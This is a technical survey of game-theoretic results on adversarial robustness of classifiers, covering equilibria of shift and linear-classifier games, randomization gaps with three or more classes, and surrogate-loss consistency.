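Near a straight decision boundary, the adversary has one best direction in which to push an input, whatever the other player does, so one can write down equilibrium strategies explicitly. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, derive them for a defender who can only shift the inputs to a fixed classifier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, derives them for a learner who chooses the weights of a linear classifier. Both games have a pure equilibrium.

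### A game of shifts

In Pal and Vidal's game there are two classes, and a fixed function $f$ labels each input $x$ by the sign of $f(x)$. They take this sign to be the true label, so the classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. The adversary adds a vector $a(x)$ to the input and the defender adds a vector $v$, each of length at most ε. The players move simultaneously, and the classifier receives

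$$x+a(x)+v.$$

The adversary wins if this point has a different label from $x$. Either player may randomize. The adversary can use a different vector for every input, but the defender must use the same $v$ for all of them. Pal and Vidal impose this restriction because many practical defenses process all inputs alike, and because a real defender sees only the perturbed input, not the original or its label.

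Adding $v$ to every input has the same effect as moving the decision boundary by $-v$, so the defender's hypothesis class consists of shifted copies of one classifier. A random shift is a simple kind of noise injection.

### When is the boundary straight enough?

Pal and Vidal decide who wins by using a linear approximation of $f$ around each input:

$$f_L(x')=f(x)+\nabla f(x)^\top(x'-x).$$

The two perturbations together can move an input by up to 2ε, so the theorem describes the real classifier only if the boundary is flat within 2ε of every input.

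Many neural networks use ReLU activations, which output zero for negative numbers and leave positive numbers unchanged. The boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces, and the assumption fails for inputs within 2ε of a place where two pieces meet, or between parallel pieces less than 2ε apart. Suppose the positive region is the strip from 0 to 1.5ε, and the input is at 0.5ε. The linear approximation includes only the boundary at 0, so the input would be safe at ε if the approximation were exact. But after a shift to ε, the adversary can push the input across the boundary at 1.5ε, which is only 0.5ε away.

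Pal and Vidal consider the assumption reasonable because the places where flat pieces meet have volume zero, but the regions within 2ε of those places have positive volume. In the plane, for example, the disc of radius 2ε around a corner has area 4πε². In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of the submitted paper, one reviewer doubted that these regions would be small in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to the meta-review, the paper also did not justify some of its assumptions convincingly.

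As evidence for the assumption, Pal and Vidal reproduce plots in which a CIFAR-10 network's decision boundary looks almost straight. Each plot shows a two-dimensional slice that extends ε in each direction, so it could miss a corner farther away or outside the slice.

### The best attack is the same for every defense

Let $m(x)=|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ be the distance from $x$ to the linearized boundary, and let $u(x)$ be the unit vector that points from the boundary straight towards $x$. After the defender's shift, the distance is

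$$m(x)+u(x)^\top v,$$

where a negative number means that the input has crossed to the wrong side. The adversary can reduce this number by at most ε, and it does so by moving the input straight towards the boundary:

$$a(x)=-\varepsilon\,u(x).$$

This is the Fast Gradient Method, an attack that computes the gradient of $f$ once and takes a single step of length ε. The best direction does not depend on the defender's shift $v$, so the attack is a best response to every defense, including random ones.

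The robust set $R(x)$ contains the shifts that protect $x$ against every attack. Since the Fast Gradient Method is the strongest attack, a shift belongs to the robust set exactly when it protects against that one:

$$R(x)=\{v:\ \|v\|_2\le\varepsilon,\ \ m(x)+u(x)^\top v\ge\varepsilon\}.$$

If $x$ is at least $2\varepsilon$ from the boundary, every permitted shift is in the robust set. If the distance is between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, the input is safe without a defense, but a shift towards the boundary can make it vulnerable. If the distance is below $\varepsilon$, only shifts that move the input away from the boundary by at least $\varepsilon-m(x)$ protect it.

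### Why one shift is enough

Let $\varphi(v)$ be the probability that $v$ lies in the robust set of a random input, which is the share of inputs that the shift $v$ saves:

$$\varphi(v)=\Pr\big(v\in R(x)\big).$$

Against the Fast Gradient Method, a defender who draws the shift $v$ at random protects a share of inputs equal to the average of $\varphi(v)$ over the draws. This average cannot exceed the maximum, $\varphi^*$, which the defender reaches by using only shifts that maximize $\varphi$. Any distribution over these shifts forms an equilibrium with the Fast Gradient Method, and the adversary's success rate at equilibrium is $1-\varphi^*$.

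Pal and Vidal state their theorem for a defender who chooses uniformly at random from the maximizing shifts. They note that a nearly identical proof works for a defender who always uses the same maximizing shift, so the game also has a pure equilibrium.

Randomizing gains nothing because the matching penny gap is zero everywhere. Each shift gives a different classifier, but at any given input the same perturbation, $-\varepsilon u(x)$, fools every classifier that is vulnerable there. An adversary who saw the defender's draw would therefore do no better than one who didn't.

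The simplest case is $f(x)=x$ on a line, with two equally likely inputs. Suppose they are at 0.5ε and −1.5ε. The positive input needs a shift of at least 0.5ε to the right. The negative input stays safe as long as the shift to the right is no more than 0.5ε. A shift of exactly 0.5ε therefore saves both. It moves the inputs to ε and −ε, and the attack can bring them only as far as 0, which counts as correct in Pal and Vidal's formula. (The example does not depend on this convention. If the negative input were at −1.6ε, a shift of 0.55ε would keep both inputs strictly on the correct side.)

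Suppose the inputs are at 0.5ε and −0.5ε. The positive input needs a shift of at least 0.5ε to the right, and the negative one needs the same to the left, so no single shift protects both. If the defender chooses between the two shifts with equal probability, each input is classified correctly half the time, and the average accuracy is still one half. No classifier of any kind can do better, because the adversary can move both inputs to 0.

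| Defender's shift | Share saved, inputs at 0.5ε and −1.5ε | Share saved, inputs at 0.5ε and −0.5ε |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.5ε | 1 | 1/2 |
| −0.5ε | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.5ε or −0.5ε, with equal probability | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Uniformly random between −ε and ε | 1/2 | 1/4 |

### Two meanings of "randomized smoothing"

In the random version of Pal and Vidal's defense, which they call "randomized smoothing", the defender adds a single vector to the input. The defender draws this vector from the shifts that maximize $\varphi$, which depend on the classifier and the data and need not be centred at zero. Randomized smoothing usually means a majority vote over copies of an input with Gaussian noise, which is a different method, so the theorem does not imply that Gaussian smoothing is optimal. Pal and Vidal conclude that a defender should choose the noise to suit the classifier.

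*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) describes the equilibrium defense as a uniform draw from all permitted shifts. This is a different strategy, and the last row of the table shows that it can be much worse. In the first example, it saves no more inputs than no defense.

Wu and colleagues also tested uniform noise on CIFAR-10 networks. They ran nine attacks on each image and counted the image as an error if any attack succeeded. The noise changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points for seven of eight adversarially trained networks, and raised it by 1.7 points for the eighth.

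### What the defender loses by treating all inputs alike

Wu and colleagues call the restriction to a constant shift "over strict", and several of the NeurIPS reviewers also objected to it. One noted that median filters and other denoising methods respond to the particular input.

Restricting the defender to constant shifts can matter when the boundary has several parts. Suppose the positive region runs from 0 to 100ε, with positive inputs at 0.5ε and 99.5ε and negative inputs at −1.5ε and 101.5ε, all equally likely. A shift of 0.5ε protects every input from misclassification except the one at 99.5ε, which needs to move the other way. No constant shift protects more than three of the four, and randomizing does not help. A defender who shifts inputs near 0 to the right and inputs near 100ε to the left protects all four. This defender is deterministic and does better because it sees the perturbed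 input.

Wu and colleagues designed a defense of this kind, Hedge Defense, which moves each input it receives in the direction that increases the sum of the losses for all classes. The idea is that adversarial training makes the score of the correct class less sensitive to perturbations, so the scores of the wrong classes should fall more. On the same eight networks, accuracy against the nine attacks rose by 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points.

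Those attacks were not adapted to the defense, so the measured gains may be too high. Wu and colleagues adapted one attack, projected gradient descent, to Hedge Defense on one network. Accuracy under attack fell from 66.4% to 65.8%, still above the undefended network's 63.2%. The adapted attack left out part of the gradient to save computation, so a stronger one may exist.

### Experiments with a single shift

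Pal and Vidal tested a deterministic shift on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). For each dataset, they trained a small convolutional network on each of the 45 pairs of its ten classes.

To find the best shift for $n$ training inputs, the defender must satisfy as many of $n$ linear inequalities as possible. This problem is NP-hard in general, as one NeurIPS reviewer pointed out. Pal and Vidal replaced the count of satisfied inequalities with a function that has useful gradients and looked for an approximate solution. The table gives the average results in percent.

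| Attack | Defense | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Fast Gradient Method | None | 53.3 | 47.4 |
| Fast Gradient Method | Shift | 71.2 | 67.4 |
| Projected gradient descent | None | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| Projected gradient descent | Shift | 94.0 | 90.3 |

These figures are what Pal and Vidal call approximate accuracy. To compute it, they replace the network around each input with its linear approximation and count how often the label stays the same under the perturbations. By this measure, the Fast Gradient Method is the stronger attack, as the theorem predicts. However, the measure is based on the theorem's main assumption, so it cannot test whether that assumption holds.

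For one pair, the digits 0 and 1, Pal and Vidal also report the accuracy of the actual network.

| Attack | Defense | Actual accuracy | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Gradient Method | None | 63.0 | 48.3 |
| Fast Gradient Method | Shift | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| Projected gradient descent | None | 47.7 | 85.6 |
| Projected gradient descent | Shift | 75.1 | 99.1 |

Projected gradient descent does more damage to the actual network than the Fast Gradient Method does, with or without the shift. The Fast Gradient Method is therefore not a best response against that network, and the two strategies do not form an equilibrium. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) calls the setting a "restricted additive-noise model" and treats the experiments as confirmation of the theorem, but they confirm it only for the linearized network.

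The shift did raise actual accuracy under projected gradient descent from 47.7% to 75.1%, although Pal and Vidal computed this attack against the unshifted network. This would make no difference with a linear boundary, but on the actual network an attack that accounts for the shift might succeed more often.

### How many samples does the defender need?

A shift that works well on the training inputs may work less well on new ones. Pal and Vidal bound this drop in performance by counting how many sets of training inputs a shift can save. Each training input contributes one hyperplane, which separates the shifts that save it from those that don't. These hyperplanes divide the space of shifts into regions, and all the shifts in one region save the same inputs. In $m$ dimensions, $n$ hyperplanes create at most on the order of $n^m$ regions.

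Let $\varphi_n(v)$ be the share of training inputs that $v$ saves. Standard results from learning theory then give

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_v\big|\varphi_n(v)-\varphi(v)\big|\;\le\;4\sqrt{\frac{m\log n}{n}}.$$

The best shift on the training data therefore saves, on average, a share of new inputs that differs from $\varphi^*$ by at most twice this amount. For a fixed number of dimensions, the difference shrinks at a rate of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$.

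For images, the factor $m$ makes the bound very weak. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a pair of digits has about 12,000 training images. Twice the right-hand side is then about 6, which is uninformative because two shares can differ by at most 1. It drops below 1 only with about 670,000 images. Pal and Vidal report faster convergence in their experiments and expect that a sharper analysis is possible. The bound also assumes that the defender finds the exact maximum of $\varphi_n$, which their algorithm does not guarantee.

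### A linear classifier with robust and non-robust features

In the game of Balcan and colleagues, the learner chooses the classifier itself, but it must be linear. Each input has several features. Given the label $y$, which is −1 or +1, feature $x_i$ has mean $y\mu_i$ and is independent of the other features. The learner picks a weight vector $w$ and predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. The adversary adds $\delta(x,y)$, which may change each feature by at most ε. The payoff is

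$$U(\delta,w)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta(x,y))\big)\Big]+\frac c2\|w\|_2^2,\qquad c>0.$$

The first term is the hinge loss, and the second discourages large weights. Moving an input costs the adversary nothing.

A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$ and robust otherwise. The adversary can make the two class means of a non-robust feature coincide, but it can only bring those of a robust feature closer together. To simplify the formulas, assume that every $\mu_i$ is at least zero, which the learner can arrange by reversing the signs of some features. The equilibrium attack is then

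$$\delta_i^*(x,y)=\begin{cases}-y\varepsilon & \text{if feature } i \text{ is robust},\\ -y\mu_i & \text{if feature } i \text{ is non-robust}.\end{cases}$$

After this attack, robust features have mean $y(\mu_i-\varepsilon)$ and non-robust features have mean zero in both classes. The learner's best response gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero and chooses the other weights to minimize

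$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\,1-\sum_{i\ \text{robust}}w_i\,(y\,x_i-\varepsilon)\Big)\Big]+\frac c2\sum_{i\ \text{robust}}w_i^2 .$$

After the attack, a non-robust feature adds only mean-zero noise to the score. The hinge loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this noise cannot lower the expected loss. Any nonzero weight on the feature also increases the second term of the payoff, so the weight is zero.

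The attack is in turn a best response to these weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the strongest attack on a linear score changes each coordinate by the full ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight. The equilibrium attack does this for the robust features, whose weights are never negative. The other features have zero weight, so changing them does not affect the score.

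For example, let ε = 0.5 and $c$ = 1/2. Suppose the first feature always equals $y$, and the second has mean $0.4y$. The attack moves the first feature to $0.5y$ and the mean of the second to zero. The learner then minimizes $\max(0,1-0.5w_1)+w_1^2/4$, which gives $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. If the adversary moved the second feature by the full 0.5, its mean would become $-0.1y$, and the learner could use it with a negative weight, so players who take turns choosing best responses may never reach the equilibrium.

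The weights are the same in every equilibrium, because equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable and the term $\tfrac c2\|w\|_2^2$ gives each attack only one best response. The attack need not be unique, since some inputs may lie so far from the boundary that their hinge loss is zero however the adversary moves them.

Against the equilibrium weights, the adversary gains nothing by perturbing non-robust features, but if it stopped, the learner would start to use those features. A penalty for perturbing would destroy this equilibrium for the same reason it would destroy the equilibrium of the two Gaussians.

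### How robust is the equilibrium classifier?

Balcan and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data with one robust feature, which matches the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 non-robust features. Each non-robust feature has mean $0.01y$ and standard deviation 0.01, and the attack budget is 0.02. Without an attack, the non-robust features together identify the label almost perfectly. The researchers inserted the strongest attack into the learner's objective and minimized the result directly, so the attacker and learner did not take turns. The trained classifier was 70% accurate with and without an attack.

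No other classifier, even a nonlinear or randomized one, can do better on these data under attack. The 2,000 features are Gaussian with the same spread in both classes, so the equilibrium attack makes their distributions identical across the two classes. Only the first feature then carries any information about the label.

They also trained linear classifiers on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, where the features are neither independent nor symmetric around zero. With direct minimization, accuracy under attack was around 50% at a budget of 96/255 and fell to zero at 128/255.

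Putting zero weight on every non-robust feature does not guarantee a low adversarial risk. If all the features are non-robust, all the weights are zero and the classifier cannot distinguish the classes. The equilibrium classifier also minimizes the hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights, so it may not make the fewest errors.

The definition of a robust feature considers only its mean, so the label can be misleading in both directions. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a feature whose class means are 2.1ε apart, which counts as robust even though an attack can make its two distributions almost identical. Another feature may have the same mean in both classes but distributions whose shapes differ so much that no permitted attack can make them similar. It counts as non-robust, and a linear classifier gains nothing from it, but a nonlinear one could rely on it safely. *Balance, Imbalance,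 and Rebalance* (2023) notes that existing equilibrium analyses of adversarial training cover only simplified models such as this one, so they do not show which features a deep network would use at equilibrium.

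## Does randomization help when there are three or more classes?

A learner who may use any classifier sometimes gains by randomizing when there are three or more classes, and an example with three data points is enough to show this. When there are only two classes, such a learner gains nothing by randomizing.

### Three points in a triangle

Suppose three equally likely inputs, each from a different class, form an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9ε. The adversary can move any two of them to their midpoint, which is 0.95ε from each. It cannot bring all three together, because even the centre of the triangle is 1.10ε from every corner.

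A deterministic classifier gives each midpoint a single label, so at least one input in every pair is vulnerable. At most one of the three inputs can then be safe, and the risk is at least 2/3. Giving every point the same label achieves this bound.

At any point within ε of two inputs, a randomized classifier can choose between their labels with equal probability, and elsewhere it can output the label of the nearest input. Each input then gets its correct label with probability at least 1/2 wherever the adversary moves it, so the risk is 1/2. No classifier does better, because the adversary can split each input's mass equally between the midpoints of the two sides that meet there, which makes two labels equally likely at every midpoint. The randomization gap is therefore 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

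The coin toss is an even mixture of two deterministic classifiers. With the corners numbered 1, 2 and 3, the first classifier outputs 1 where the balls around 1 and 2 overlap, 2 where those around 2 and 3 overlap, and 3 where those around 3 and 1 overlap. The second outputs the other label in each overlap. Each classifier has an adversarial risk of 1, but at every input the adversary needs a different perturbation to fool each one. The matching penny gap at these inputs is 1/2, so the mixture's risk is 1/2.

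The threshold argument for two classes fails here because, in each overlap, two labels pass a threshold below 1/2 and none pass a higher one.

The gap exists only for a narrow range of distances.

| Side of the triangle | Best deterministic risk | Best randomized risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most √3 ε ≈ 1.73ε | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Above √3 ε, up to 2ε | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Above 2ε | 0 | 0 | 0 |

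In the first row, the adversary can move all three inputs to the centre, where any classifier is wrong with probability at least 2/3.

In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) worked out the three-point case for general probabilities $w_1\ge w_2\ge w_3$. When every two balls intersect but all three share no point, and $w_1$ is below 1/2, the best randomized risk is still 1/2, while the best deterministic risk is $1-w_1$. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, for example, the gap is 0.10. The adversary moves probability 0.25 from each of the first two classes to their midpoint, 0.15 from each of the first and third to theirs, and 0.10 from each of the second and third to theirs.

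If $w_1$ is at least 1/2, there is no gap. The adversary can pair all the mass of the other two classes with mass from the first, and the learner can then do no better than always answering with the first class. Pairing the second class with the third would only help the learner, since it would leave more of the first class unpaired.

### More classes at equal distances

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, extend the triangle to $K$ classes. They place one input of each class at the points (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on in $K$ dimensions, all equally likely. Every two inputs are √2 apart, so at a budget of 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 the balls meet in pairs but never three at a time. A deterministic classifier can protect only one input and has a risk of at least $1-1/K$. Tossing a coin in each overlap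 gives a risk of 1/2. The gap is

$$\frac12-\frac1K .$$

At larger budgets, more balls meet at once. The balls around any $m$ inputs share a point once ε is at least $\sqrt{(m-1)/m}$. If $m$ is the largest number that can meet, the learner can give each class within reach a probability of at least $1/m$. The adversary can prevent it from doing better by splitting each input's mass equally among all groups of $m$ that include it. The gap is then $1/m-1/K$. The table shows the results for ten classes.

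| Budget ε | Inputs that can meet | Best deterministic risk | Best randomized risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.707 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.707 to 0.816 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.816 to 0.866 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.866 to 0.894 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.949 and above | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

### Conflicts as a packing problem

For any finite set of data points, the two optimal risks depend only on the points' probabilities and on which groups of points the adversary can move to the same location. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues record these groups in a conflict hypergraph, a structure they credit to Dai and colleagues. Its vertices are the data points, and its hyperedges can join any number of them, not just two as in an ordinary graph. A set of points forms a hyperedge if their labels are all different and some location lies within ε of every point. Single points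 also count as hyperedges. The conflict graph keeps only the hyperedges that join two points.

A deterministic classifier gives one label to each location, so it can protect at most one point in any hyperedge. Let $q_i$ be 1 if it protects point $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be the point's probability. The best deterministic accuracy under attack is the largest value of

$$\sum_i w_i q_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in e}q_i\le 1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e .$$

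This is the set packing problem from combinatorics. For randomized classifiers, the formula is the same except that $q_i$ can be any number from 0 to 1, which makes it a fractional set packing problem. $q_i$ is the lowest probability the classifier assigns to the correct label within ε of point $i$. The sum over a hyperedge cannot exceed 1 because the probabilities of all labels at the common location add up to 1.

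Conversely, every solution of either problem yields a classifier. At a location $x$, the learner gives each class a probability equal to the largest $q_i$ among the points of that class within ε of $x$. These points form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and the learner can assign any remaining probability to any class. If every $q_i$ is 0 or 1, the classifier is deterministic. The randomization gap is therefore the difference between the fractional optimum and the whole-number optimum.

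For example, suppose five equally likely points form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours. A regular pentagon with sides of 1.9ε has this property, since its diagonals are about 3.07ε. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five points, so its risk is at least 3/5. Setting every $q_i$ to 1/2 gives a risk of 1/2. This is optimal, because adding the five constraints $q_i+q_{i+1}\le1$ shows that the $q_i$ sum to at most 5/2, so the gap is 1/10. Three classes are enough, with labels 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 around the ring.

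### Which data sets can have a gap?

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the gap is zero unless the conflicts contain at least one of three patterns.

- **An uncovered clique** is a group of points that all conflict in pairs but that the adversary cannot bring to one location. The triangle with sides of 1.9ε is the smallest case.
- **An odd hole** is a ring with an odd number of points, at least five, in which each point conflicts with its two neighbours and with no other point of the ring.
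- **An odd anti-hole** has the opposite conflicts: each point in an odd ring conflicts with every other point except its two neighbours. With five points this is again a ring like the pentagon, so new cases begin at seven.

Suppose the conflicts among seven equally likely points form an anti-hole, and the adversary can bring together any group of points that all conflict with one another. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two points, which must not conflict, so its accuracy is at most 2/7. The largest groups the adversary can bring together have three points, so a randomized classifier can classify each point correctly with probability 1/3, which improves accuracy by 1/3 − 2/7 = 1/21.

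The proof compares the real adversary with a stronger one who can bring together any group of points that conflict in pairs. Let $F$ and $F'$ be the best randomized accuracies against the real and the stronger adversary. The best deterministic accuracy $D$ is the same against both, because a deterministic classifier can protect a set of points exactly when no two of them conflict. The gap therefore splits into two terms, neither of which can be negative:

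$$F-D=(F-F')+(F'-D).$$

The first term is zero if there are no uncovered cliques, since the two adversaries then have the same options. The second is zero if the conflict graph is perfect, meaning it has no odd holes or odd anti-holes. This follows from a classical theorem that a fractional packing problem with one constraint per clique has a whole-number optimum for every choice of weights exactly when the graph is perfect.

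If one of the patterns is present, some choice of probabilities for the points produces a gap, but a given choice may not. For example, the triangle with $w_1\ge 1/2$ has an uncovered clique but no gap. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that checking for the patterns takes polynomial time. Deciding whether the gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They conjecture that, for the same reason, no efficiently checkable condition is both necessary and sufficient for a gap.

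With two classes, every conflict joins a point of one class to a point of the other, so the conflict graph is bipartite. Labels must alternate around any ring, so no ring can have an odd number of points. Bipartite graphs are perfect, and their largest cliques are pairs, which are hyperedges by definition. None of the three patterns can therefore occur, and the gap is zero, which agrees with the threshold proof.

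The norm also matters. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the balls are axis-aligned boxes, and if every two boxes in a set intersect, they all share a common point. Uncovered cliques like the one in the triangle example therefore cannot occur, but odd holes are still possible. With ε = 0.5, the points (0, 0), (0.9, 0.3), (1.2, 1.2), (0.3, 1.5) and (−0.4, 0.7) form a ring of five, so the labels 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 give a gap of 1/10 in this norm too.

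### How large can the gap be?

A weaker form of the threshold argument works for $K$ classes and bounds the gap for every data distribution. Let $f_j(x)$ be the probability that a randomized classifier gives $x$ the label $j$. Pick a label $k$ and a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1/2. Define a deterministic classifier that outputs a label $j\ne k$ if $f_j(x)>1-t$, and outputs $k$ if no other label passes this test. At most one label can pass, because $1-t$ is above 1/2.

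Now take an input with label $y$, and let $q$ be the lowest value of $f_y$ within ε of it. The deterministic classifier is safe at this input if $k=y$ and $q>t$, or if $k\ne y$ and $q>1-t$. If we draw $k$ uniformly from the $K$ labels and $t$ uniformly from 0 to 1/2, the probability of safety is at least

$$q-\Big(1-\frac2K\Big)\min(q,\,1-q).$$

Some choice of $k$ and $t$ does at least as well as the average. If $R^*$ is the lowest randomized risk, averaging over the data gives

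$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac2K\Big)\min(R^*,\,1-R^*)\;\le\;\frac12-\frac1K .$$

For two classes the limit is zero. The triangle reaches the limit for three classes, and the equidistant points reach it for every $K$. With ten classes, the gap is at most 0.4. The gap is also small whenever the randomized risk is small. If the best randomized classifier errs on 5% of inputs under attack, some deterministic one errs on at most about 9%.

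The equidistant example has only one data point per class. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct others with many points per class, for every $\ell_p$ norm with $p>1$, including $\ell_\infty$. They use graphs without triangles, so no location is within reach of three classes and some randomized classifier has a risk of at most 1/2. In these graphs, every set of mutually non-conflicting points is also a small share of the whole, so every deterministic classifier has a risk close to 1. In enough dimensions, any such graph is the conflict graph of some data set.

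The graphs come from a procedure by Chung, Cleve and Dagum, which starts from a triangle-free graph and repeatedly joins six copies of the current one. Starting from $n_0$ equally likely points, the gap after $t$ rounds is at least

$$\frac12-\Big(\frac23\Big)^t n_0 .$$

Starting from a ring of five points, this formula guarantees a gap of 0.4 only after ten rounds, when there are about 300 million points. The formula is only a lower bound, so the gap may reach 0.4 much sooner. All the triangle-free examples rely on odd holes, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues leave open whether anti-holes can also produce gaps near 1/2.

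### Transport between several classes

Packing describes the learner's problem. García Trillos and colleagues studied the adversary's problem and derived a formula that also covers data with infinitely many points. With two classes of equal size, the adversary's best attack pairs as much of one class as possible with the other. With $K$ classes, the adversary can form groups of inputs from up to $K$ classes and move each group to a common location.

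For each non-empty set $A$ of classes, let $\pi_A$ describe the groups that contain one input from every class in $A$. Each group must have a location within ε of all its members, and every bit of data must belong to some group. The learner can be right about only one class per group, so the best randomized accuracy is the smallest total mass of groups:

$$1-R^*=\min_{\{\pi_A\}}\ \sum_A \pi_A(\text{all groups}).$$

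In the triangle, the adversary forms three kinds of pairs, each with mass 1/6. Each input belongs to two of them, which uses all of its probability of 1/3, and the three masses add up to 1/2. For finite data, this minimization is the linear-programming dual of fractional set packing, so the two problems have the same value.

The adversary sometimes does better with smaller groups. Suppose there are six equally likely inputs. Three of them can all meet, and each of these can also meet a different one of the remaining three, which can meet nothing else. If the adversary groups the first three together, the other three are left alone, which makes four groups and an accuracy of 4/6. If it pairs each of the first three with its own partner instead, there are three groups and the accuracy falls to 3/6.

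Multimarginal optimal transport couples several distributions at once, rather than the usual two. García Trillos and colleagues put their problem in this form by adding an artificial "ghost" element to the data, which fills the empty places in groups with fewer than $K$ members. Their formula also allows other attack costs, which they add to each group's mass.

### Deterministic or probabilistic?

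The multimarginal theorem shows that the game has no duality gap when the learner can use any classifier that outputs probabilities. A deterministic classifier may not reach the same risk, as the triangle shows. An equilibrium classifier must achieve the value of the game, so when the randomization gap is positive, no deterministic classifier can be part of an equilibrium. Pydi and Jog's pure equilibrium therefore does not, in general, extend to three classes.

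The 2022 paper builds an equilibrium from the solutions of the transport problem and its dual. Its original formula for the classifier could give negative probabilities, so García Trillos and colleagues changed it in a corrected version. They also added the condition that the resulting classifier be measurable, which they note holds for finite data or a continuous attack cost. The cost for a perturbation budget is not continuous, because it jumps from zero to infinity at distance ε.

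*On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* fills this gap. García Trillos and colleagues approximate the budget from below by a sequence of continuous costs, solve the game for each, and prove that a Borel classifier still solves the game in the limit. The resulting equilibrium theorem also covers the penalized game.

| Source | Data | Classifier | Result |
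|---|---|---|---|
| García Trillos and colleagues, transport paper | Any distribution | Probabilistic | No duality gap |
| García Trillos and colleagues, existence paper | Any distribution | Probabilistic | An equilibrium exists |
| García Trillos and colleagues, existence paper | Any distribution, two classes | Deterministic | An optimal classifier exists |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues | Finitely many points | Both | Each optimum solves a packing problem |

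For finitely many points, an optimal deterministic classifier exists with any number of classes, because there are only finitely many sets of points to protect. Neither paper by García Trillos and colleagues proves that such a classifier exists for continuous data with three or more classes. They explain that one two-class method is hard to extend because it would adjust each label's probability separately, and the adjusted probabilities could add up to more than 1.

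### Continuous distributions and real data

The gap persists when each class is spread over a region instead of concentrated at a point. We can replace each corner of the triangle with a disc of radius 0.02ε and spread the inputs of that class evenly over it. Any two inputs from different classes are at most 1.94ε apart, so the adversary can still bring them together, but no location is within ε of all three discs. If a deterministic classifier is safe at any input of one class, it is vulnerable at every input of the other two. Its risk is therefore at least 2/3, while a classifier that tosses a coin in the overlaps still has risk 1/2.

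Randomization can also help when the classes overlap. If 5% of the data follow any other distribution, such as a Gaussian over the whole plane for every class, the deterministic risk is at least 0.633 and the randomized risk is at most 0.525, a gap of more than 0.10.

These examples show that gaps can occur with continuous data, but not how common they are. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues do not resolve the general case. They expect that infinite graphs and infinite linear programs could handle data with infinitely many separate points, and that other distributions would need optimal transport.

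There is even less evidence from real data. García Trillos and colleagues computed optimal randomized risks for four-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but did not compute the deterministic optimum for comparison. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues report no experiments. BARRE's gains on CIFAR-10 do not settle the question either, because it uses a limited family of networks.

On a small data set, one could measure the gap by solving both packing problems. If no inputs conflict, the gap is zero for that sample, but it might not be zero for the distribution, since new inputs could fall closer together.

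## Can training on a surrogate loss reach the optimal adversarial risk?

Researchers usually train a classifier by minimizing a surrogate loss, which is easier to optimize than the number of errors, and expect the errors to fall with it. With two classes and an adversary, this expectation is correct for every data distribution if the loss is one of certain non-convex losses, but only for some distributions if the loss is convex, as it usually is.

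### Why training replaces the 0-1 loss

A two-class learner usually computes a real-valued score $f(x)$ and labels $x$ positive if the score is above zero. A tiny change in the score almost never changes the label, so the slope of the 0-1 loss is zero wherever it exists, and its gradient gives no direction for improving the score. Minimizing the number of training errors is also NP-hard in general, according to a proof by Ben-David, Eiron and Long cited in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022).

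A surrogate replaces the 0-1 loss by $\phi(yf(x))$, where φ is a function that never increases and tends to 0 for large arguments. The product $yf(x)$, called the margin, is large when the score is confidently right. The hinge loss is $\phi(\alpha)=\max(0,1-\alpha)$, and the exponential loss is $\phi(\alpha)=e^{-\alpha}$. Under attack, the learner minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk

$$R^\phi_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(yf(x')\big)\Big].$$

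Adversarial training does this only approximately, because the attacks it trains on need not be the worst possible.

### Calibration and consistency

Consider a single point that is positive with probability η. If its score is α, its expected surrogate loss is the conditional risk

$$C_\phi(\eta,\alpha)=\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha),$$

and $C^*_\phi(\eta)$ is the lowest value that any score can give. A loss is calibrated if, for every η, scores that drive the conditional risk to its minimum also drive the probability of error to its minimum, $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$.

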